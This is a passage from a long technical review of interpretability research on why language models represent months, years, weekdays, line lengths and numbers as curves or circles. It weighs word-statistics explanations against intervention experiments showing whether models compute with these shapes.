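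tan k = −2k and tan k = k/(1 + 6k²),

and setting σ = 2 turns the conditions for years into the same two equations. Their smallest positive solutions are k = 1.84 and k = 3.19, half of the 3.67 and 6.39 found for the House. The eigenvalues differ by a constant factor of 4. Half of that comes from the ½ in classical MDS and half from the doubled length of the line.

When σ is very large, the similarity is close to 1 − |x − y|/σ, which falls linearly with distance. The conditions then become cos k = 0 for the rising waves and sin k = 0 for the arched ones, so k = π/2, π, 3π/2 and so on. On a line from 0 to 1, these waves are the same cosines that PCA extracts from a long random walk.

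Karkada and colleagues do not cite the voting paper. They credit the general method of solution to a 1957 paper by Youla on random signals. They remark that slices through a two-dimensional grid have a "horseshoe-like geometry", but they cite none of the statistical work on horseshoes. They present Lissajous curves in word vectors as a new prediction. The prediction is new for words, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein had derived such curves for random walks in 2018.

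The omission does not weaken the derivation. The paper adds to the older work by showing that ordinary text supplies the decaying similarity, and by covering the periodic case and general values of σ. But a reader who knows the older work will read less into the curve, because an ordering and a similarity that fades with distance are enough to produce it. The bend is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything more about time.

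### How well the predictions fit

The researchers estimated σ from the co-occurrence table before comparing the curves, so they could not adjust it to improve the match. For the word vectors, the theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right, but usually not their absolute sizes. The simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in practice about half of them are negative.

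Several departures from the ideal curve had identifiable causes. "May" is also a verb, which pulled its word vector away from the circle, so the researchers left it out when computing the PCA axes. In the language model, "May" on its own stayed out of place through all the layers, but in the longer prompt about months, the distortion faded from layer to layer. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar.

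For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts slow waves across the map. Word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma all showed such waves, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from months and years. The researchers chose the two parameters of the similarity function by eye, and they dropped Gemma's first component because it mostly reflected whether a state's name had two tokens.

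The comparison with Gemma matters most, because Gemma's activations did not come from diagonalising M. But the comparison rests mainly on how the plots look, and the proofs cover only word vectors. Pair counts alone can't explain why "May" moves back towards the circle in later layers, or when a shape should appear. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) calls the theory "a unifying explanation" for circular patterns, but it studies how arrangements of colours, pitches, tastes and emotions appear and disappear between layers.

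### Deleting every pair of months

Word vectors for the months form a circle in the right order even without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed the circle, and the dot products of their new vectors came close to the original entries.

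Other words still carried the information. "Ski" occurs more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the opposite, so December and August differ even if no text mentions both. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the altered table exactly, including its zeros. Vectors with only 1,000 dimensions mainly capture the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, and the season is one of them.

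The researchers describe this with a simple model. Word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over t gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on g. Translation symmetry is then a result and no longer an assumption. The eigenvalues of the slow seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries however many words there are. In a large vocabulary, the deletion barely disturbs the leading waves.

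To test the explanation, the researchers built a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with all month pairs deleted, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order. As they added more seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of those words. Adding random words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

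The helper words' success is less surprising because the researchers found them by using the known order of the months to search for words with a yearly pattern. The number words' failure is still good evidence that the information comes from the season. Removing an ordering from a model's training text would also require removing its traces from the rest of the vocabulary.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the month circle with a different method. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and ran PCA on the twelve columns for the months. This produced a circle without any trained network. A network trained to compress the 10,000 columns into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them also arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" on the same side as December.

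Their work also shows that the statistics don't produce a circle in every network. In a smaller experiment, they gave networks 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle. A nonlinear network with fewer than six hidden units arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own direction, and there was no circle. The correlations shape a network's geometry only if something makes the network compress its input.

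### Reading dates and places from activations

Waves also help to explain why a simple formula can recover a date from a vector. On a cycle, the position x between −1 and 1 is a sum of sines:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The nth sine accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance in x. Each sine comes with a cosine, so the first ten components contain five sines. A weighted sum of those five sines leaves about 11 percent of the variance unexplained, and using twenty components leaves about 6 percent. Karkada and colleagues prove that with k components, the squared error falls as 1/k for a cycle and as 1/√k for a two-dimensional map.

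They tested this on the years from 1900 to 2020 by fitting a linear formula to 60 years chosen at random and predicting 60 others. They repeated this 100 times and report that the error on the years used for fitting fell at the predicted rate. The experiment is a loose test of the theorem, because the theorem concerns cycles, where the position has to jump from 1 back to −1, and a timeline has no such jump. If σ were 2, the first component of a timeline would by itself account for 97 percent of the variance in position.

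The result they wanted to explain came from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 language models, then fitted linear formulas to predict each place's location and each figure's year of death from the activations. On names held back from the fitting, the formulas for the largest model explained 91 percent of the variance in location and 84 percent in year of death. They concluded that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", but warned that a model may not use the information a formula can extract from it.

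A formula could score well even if the model had no map, by recognising a place's country and supplying that country's coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving whole countries out of the fitting. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The formula put the omitted countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a real map.

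Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same method to word vectors made without a language model. The average of the vectors for the words in a name explained 50 to 59 percent of the variance in location and 42 to 57 percent of the variance in year of death. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish two places with the same name, explained 79 percent for location and 80 percent for year of death. For the same names, the smallest Llama-2 model explained about 90 and 82 percent, respectively.

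Most of this accuracy came from sorting names into the right country or century. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would explain 96 percent of the variance in location. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Within centuries, none of the language models or averaged word vectors did better than 0.12. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than a constant guess.

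These findings support the view that much of the structure comes from word statistics. They also suggest that similarity may not fade evenly with distance, because the words used about towns may change abruptly at a border. The test on US states could not show this because it treated each state as a single point.

### A different account of the bend

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from distances between ideas rather than from word counts. They assume that when two values are close, as neighbouring years are, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between the values. Under this assumption, they prove that distance along the curve is proportional to distance in time.

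Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years fell along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, gave distances that matched those along the curve with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale 1990 and 1995 are four times as far apart as 1910 and 1915, which conflicts with translation symmetry on the ordinary calendar. They chose the logarithm after seeing that even spacing failed, so the high correlation needs confirmation on another model. Even spacing fitted well for the 365 dates of the year in vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, with a correlation of 0.97.

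The two theories also make different predictions for dates that are close together. On the smooth curve of Modell and colleagues, halving the time between two dates halves the distance between their vectors. With an exponential similarity, the squared distance is proportional to the time gap, so halving the gap reduces the distance by a factor of only 1.4, and the path is as jagged as a random walk. With σ = 2, a path through 321 evenly spaced years would be about 22 times as long as the straight line between its ends. Both descriptions can hold if one keeps only the first few components, because the slow waves are smooth and the fast ones cause the jaggedness. Modell and colleagues usually had to project the vectors onto a few dimensions before distances along the curve matched a simple scale.

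Researchers have suggested that the bend is useful. A network's next layer begins with weighted sums of its input. If the years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum could recover the year but could not compute its square or single out a decade in the middle. A curve that winds through several dimensions makes such calculations possible. This may be an advantage, but it isn't needed to explain the bend, because the Wikipedia word vectors have the same bend even though they don't feed into another layer.

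It is also open to dispute whether models represent anything between the words. The formulas define a position halfway between January and February, but text contains only twelve month names. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the similar circle of weekdays behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

### Predicting the curve from similarity alone

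An analyst who finds a curve in ordered data can calculate what curve similarity alone would produce. The analyst averages the similarity of all pairs the same distance apart in the order and builds an idealised table from the averages. They then centre the table, find its eigenvectors, and compare the resulting curves and eigenvalues with the observed ones. If the similarities come from the training text, this tests whether word statistics can account for the model's geometry. If they come from the model's activations, it tests only whether distance in the order explains the shape.

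Storan and colleagues compared the predicted and actual positions of the months. The average cosine between them was 0.96 in the first four components, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. Shuffling is a weak baseline here too, since any smooth cycle would score higher. The paired eigenvalues and the angles between months are more specific evidence. For a timeline, the analyst should compare several components, since by De Leeuw's argument many kinds of decaying similarity give a U in the first two.

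The same comparison works for more complicated shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that the activations of Mistral Large 2 for 38 stars and constellations lie on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues showed that if the similarity between two objects depended only on the angle between them, the first three components would form a sphere and the later ones would form faster waves over its surface. They found this pattern in five of the seven models they examined. Word vectors from four astronomy books, only 131,000 words in total, reproduced the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55.

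If the prediction closely matches the curve, circle or sphere, the shape adds no information beyond the similarities. Evidence of anything more has to come from an intervention or from places where the prediction fails. For example, it misses the kinks at the world wars, which reflect what Wikipedia's authors write about. It also misses the resemblance between Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935, which reflects how the model processes numbers.

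## Days, line lengths and numbers: testing whether a network uses the shape

Word statistics can explain why a language model arranges the weekdays in a circle, but the model might still use that circle to compute which day comes four days after Monday. Only an intervention can show whether it does.

Some interventions don't test the shape, though. If a researcher replaces the whole activation for Monday with the one for Tuesday, the answer should move forward by a day whether the seven days lie on a circle, along a line or in no order. The swap shows only that the activation contains the day. To show that the network computes with the circle, a researcher needs an experiment whose result would change if the seven points were arranged differently.

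### A search for circles

Many researchers had assumed that language models represent each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that need at least two dimensions. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into two coordinates that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and a word that activates "poodle" would not normally activate "beagle". A circle can't be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, if one coordinate is 0, the other must be 1 or −1, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

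Real activations are too noisy for exact definitions, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other (their mutual information), at the rotation where this is lowest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

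They searched for candidates in three steps.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
2. Group dictionary directions that point in similar ways. Rebuilding a circle from only a few directions at a time takes many directions spaced around it, and neighbouring ones are similar, so they tend to end up in the same group.
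3. Rebuild the activations from one group's directions alone, run PCA, and look at the plots.

This revealed circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

### Thousands of panels

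Engels and colleagues inspected by hand about 500 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and about 2,000 of 2,700 in Mistral. For GPT-2 they used the first four components, which form six pairs. People who look through thousands of two-dimensional plots will notice shapes they already know, such as circles, and may miss a structure that needs four dimensions or has no familiar name. They may also find shapes that arose by chance.

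Coincidence is easy to rule out for the months, because twelve months can go around a circle in almost 20 million different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, which is far more than the number of panels. Seven days can go around in only 360 orders, so a large enough search might find the calendar order by luck.

The preference for familiar shapes is harder to dismiss. The best reply is that the circles also ranked as unusual on scores that a program can calculate without anyone looking at a plot. When Engels and colleagues combined the two scores to rank the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. But another way of combining the scores put the months 105th. Both rankings also used only two-dimensional projections, so they could miss the same structures as a person looking at plots.

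Even in the better ranking, 25 other groups scored higher than the months. Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring features, or there may be few to find. The search is good evidence that these circles exist, but it provides little evidence about how common such shapes are. It would have been more informative if they had chosen the score before looking at any plots and reported what every high-scoring group contained.

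### Moving a day around its circle

To test whether the models used the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct weekdays and 12 correct months. GPT-2 therefore can't do the arithmetic even though it has both circles, so a clear circle isn't evidence that a model can calculate with it.

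For the other two models, the researchers reduced the activation at the name of the day to five principal components and fitted a linear formula that mapped these components to a point on a circle. They moved the point to a different day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

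They also tried the plane that the autoencoder search had found in Mistral, which had not been fitted to these questions. When they used it in layer 8, the new answer's score was higher than the old answer's by an average of 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the plane fitted to the task. This partly addresses the worry about selection, because a plane chosen from plots also worked in a separate experiment.

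The experiments are strong evidence that the models take the day from this plane. They are weaker evidence that the circle matters, because later layers could tell seven points apart in almost any arrangement. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. The same thing would happen if later layers matched the point to the closest of seven directions. None of these results shows that the models add days by rotating a point, although the researchers call the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" for these tasks.

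### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model that used rotation would instead move August's point half a turn.

They first located the addition in layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. Then they took the part of the activation that held the result in one prompt and put it into the activation for another. Moving it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and moving it from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14. More than 60 percent of the transfers from months to addition produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month.

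The model can't have been using a twelve-month circle when it added. The sums 3 and 15 both stand for March, so they would share one place on that circle, yet after a transplant they came out as different numbers. The timing is also consistent with this, because the circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition.

The model used different circles from the ones in the plots of months. In layer 18 it represented each sum on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced much of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent.

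These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions. Moving the point from August to September gives the model a 9 to add instead of an 8, which changes the answer, as Engels and colleagues observed. The model can store the question in the month circle and work out the answer elsewhere. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and warn that others may work differently.

### The space between Monday and Tuesday

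A plot of weekdays contains only seven groups of points, but Engels and colleagues offered some evidence that the parts of the circle between them also have meaning. In Mistral, the activation for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, and the one for "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

Gupta and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times on each of the seven days. The times shifted the points in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the points by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

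They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday along the ring towards a neighbouring day. This hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. Moving the activation by the same amount along the difference between late and early, which lies outside the ring, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

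Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the ring in equal steps in layer 2. Later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, as one would expect from seven separate states. This pattern could arise partly because the model's vocabulary has only seven names for days. When they removed those names from the measured output, the pattern weakened but remained.

In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found other words in some of the gaps, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But these are also separate words, so they don't show that every point on the circle has a meaning.

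### Counting the characters in a line

Anthropic's study of line breaking, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, provides the best evidence that a network can compute with a curve. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to count the characters so far in the line, compare the count with the width, and decide whether the next word fits. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

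The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. These lay along a twisting curve, and it took six components to capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear formula could still recover the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit, so a good linear fit does not show that the counts lie along a straight line.

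Their early attempt with linear formulas failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They made progress after an automated method picked out features active for particular ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. Only then did they look for the curve connecting those features, so this plot was not their starting point.

The curve matters in the model's attention heads. To decide how much attention to pay to an earlier position, a head multiplies the activations at the current and earlier positions by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. Suppose that a count of i characters lies at angle iθ on a circle, and a line width of k characters at angle kθ. If the head rotates the count by five steps, the dot product is

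cos((i + 5 − k)θ).

The dot product is largest when five characters remain (k = i + 5), whatever the width of the line. Straight-line representations can't do this, because if the count and the width were each a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. It would be larger for character 60 of a 100-character line than for character 45 of a 50-character line, although the second is much closer to the end of its line.

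A single circle would still separate nearby counts poorly. If 150 counts shared one full turn, each step would be 2.4 degrees, and an error of five characters would reduce the dot product by only 2 percent. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart.

The researchers found attention heads in Haiku whose matrices twist the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. One head's output did not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the outputs of other heads, with different offsets between count and width, did. Together, the heads' outputs formed a new curve, mostly in two dimensions, that represented the number of characters remaining.

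### Changing the count

The researchers also altered the count itself. Removing the six dimensions of the curve had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next item was a line break. In another test, the last line of a prompt was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for a different count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

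Like the weekday interventions, these alone show where the network represents the count, but not that the shape of the representation matters. The evidence that the shape matters comes from the attention heads, whose matrices perform an operation that requires a bent curve.

The account also led to a successful prediction about the model's mistakes. Some heads that count from the last line break also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark a new starting point in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text disrupted the line-break prediction, although the line's length had not changed. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. This supports the account of how the heads count but doesn't test the curve separately.

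The calculation depends less on the curve in its last step. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary then separates the words that fit from those that don't.

### A small model that finds the largest number

*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies a network small enough to analyse completely. The network receives 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in random order and, after each one, must output the largest so far. Each number i has a learned vector Eᵢ with 128 entries. The attention from number q to number m depends on the dot product E_q · E_m, and a second table of vectors U converts the result into an answer. The network was right more than 99.9 percent of the time in all four training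 runs.

The network must pick out the largest number, which requires knowing the order, and then name it, which requires knowing exactly which number it is. The simplest vectors for comparing numbers lie along a single ray, Eᵢ = aᵢp, where p is a fixed direction and aᵢ grows with the number. The attention score is then a_q × a_m, which is always highest for the largest number.

But the network can't name numbers on such a ray. The score of answer j would be aᵢ(p · Uⱼ), and since aᵢ multiplies the score of every answer equally, the same answer would always win. The vectors need something besides their position along the ray, though it does not have to be a curve. If Eᵢ = (aᵢ, 1) and Uⱼ = (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²), the score of answer j is

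2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

which is highest when j = i. These vectors lie on a straight line that misses the origin.

The trained network nevertheless learned a curve. Its first principal component held 70 percent of the variance and rose almost perfectly with the number. The other components formed swirls. Nearly all the variation in the attention scores came from the first component, while the others let the network tell numbers apart.

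### Exchanging one part of the curve

To test this division, Hindupur and colleagues swapped parts of the vectors. Suppose the second number is 500, the largest so far, and 600 comes later. They give 500 the first component of 800 and leave the rest unchanged. If that component holds only the order, the network should still output 500, but it should keep doing so after 600 appears. If they instead give 500 everything from 800 except the first component, the network should output 800 and then switch to 600 at the normal time.

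| Part taken from the larger number | Positions where its order transferred | Positions where its identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 40% | under 1% |
| Everything else | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | nearly all | nearly all |

The separation is clear, even though the order transferred at only 40 percent of positions. The failures were concentrated where the larger number was only slightly above its competitor. In these cases, the altered number usually still received the highest attention score, but the network also spread its attention over other numbers. In a second experiment with the numbers spaced further apart, exchanging the first component produced the predicted answer 87 percent of the time.

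The control is less convincing. Exchanging the second component or a random direction transferred nothing, but numbers differ mostly along the first component, so these changes were much smaller, averaging 2.2 and 1.1 compared with 12.5 for the first component. The difference in results may come partly from the size of the changes rather than their direction.

Hindupur and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that predicted the number from its vector with an R² of 0.981. The formula's direction was about 78 degrees from the first component (a cosine of 0.216), so a researcher who relied on the formula would have missed the direction that controls the comparison. A formula can recover a number by combining small differences in many dimensions, including ones that play little part in the comparison.

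Changing the network's design showed that comparison was responsible for that direction. When the researchers based attention on distances instead of dot products, the first component's share of the variance fell to 2.7 percent, although accuracy was still 96.3 percent. When they changed how the network outputs its answer so that a straight ray could have worked, the swirls remained, so the need to output numbers doesn't fully explain the shape of the rest of the curve.

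### Why a network can ignore most of a curve

When part of a network takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, the result depends only on how far the activation lies along one direction. A curve that winds through 128 dimensions can be almost straight when projected onto one direction, and bends in other directions don't affect an operation that uses only this projection. Another part of the network can use a different projection of the same curve.

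Hindupur and colleagues contrast a "crystal-like" view, in which an intervention has to follow the curve as a whole, with a "clay-like" view, in which different parts of the curve are used for different operations. Their exchange experiment directly supports the clay-like view for the small network. A vector with the order of 800 and the identity of 500 matches no number on the curve, yet the network often responded to it exactly as predicted.

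A network built for one task may be unusually tidy, but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) had already found that Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, compares pairs of two-digit numbers without using the whole curve. Engels and colleagues mention that earlier researchers found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers up to 100 in GPT-2 but could not show that the model used it.

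Qwen's activations for the numbers also formed a curve, but swapping the activation along a single direction in layer 13 was enough to change which number it chose. An attention head then copied the first number to the position of the second, along a nearly perpendicular direction, so a point in a plane represented the pair. Moving that point changed the answer predictably, although the plane covers only 2 of the 3,584 dimensions at that position.

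The result also resembles the way the small network separated order from identity. When the researchers transplanted activations from a comparison of 60 and 10 into a comparison of 3 and 10, Qwen answered 3, not 60. The transplant conveyed that the first number was larger, but not which number it was. The experiment covers only one task, and the researchers accept that other tasks, such as addition, may depend on more of the curve.

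### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared curved and straight paths for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 points along each path.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any day. The researchers measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across all four tasks, the distance was about 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

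This result is useful to anyone who wants to change a model's answer gradually. It is weaker evidence that the smooth bend matters, because the curve goes through the averages for the days in between. Inserting the average for Wednesday should make the model answer "Wednesday" whatever the shape of the path on either side. Straight segments joining the same averages would be a fairer comparison.

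A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from the outputs they wanted and used a program to search for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The program was free to leave the curve, but it could search only within the 32 directions in which the activations varied most.

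Both experiments used layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the outputs changed fairly smoothly when they steered there but in steps when they steered in layer 2. The smooth change at layer 28 may show only that the model can divide its probability between two neighbouring days, not that it represents a time between them.

The findings on steering and on comparison are compatible. Moving along the curve changes order and identity together, so it is a sensible way to turn a complete representation of Monday into one of Tuesday. A researcher has to leave the curve to change which of two numbers a model treats as larger without changing which numbers it represents.

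### Interventions that test the shape

A good test of whether a network uses a shape changes the geometry without changing the information. For steering, an analyst can compare steering along the smooth curve with steering along straight segments through the same averages, in both an early and a late layer. If the curve has several components, the analyst can swap each one separately and then all of them together. The control changes should be as large as the changes being tested, since a small change may have no effect in any direction.

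The most revealing inputs for testing arithmetic on a circle are those whose sums fall at the same point, such as 3 and 15 for months.
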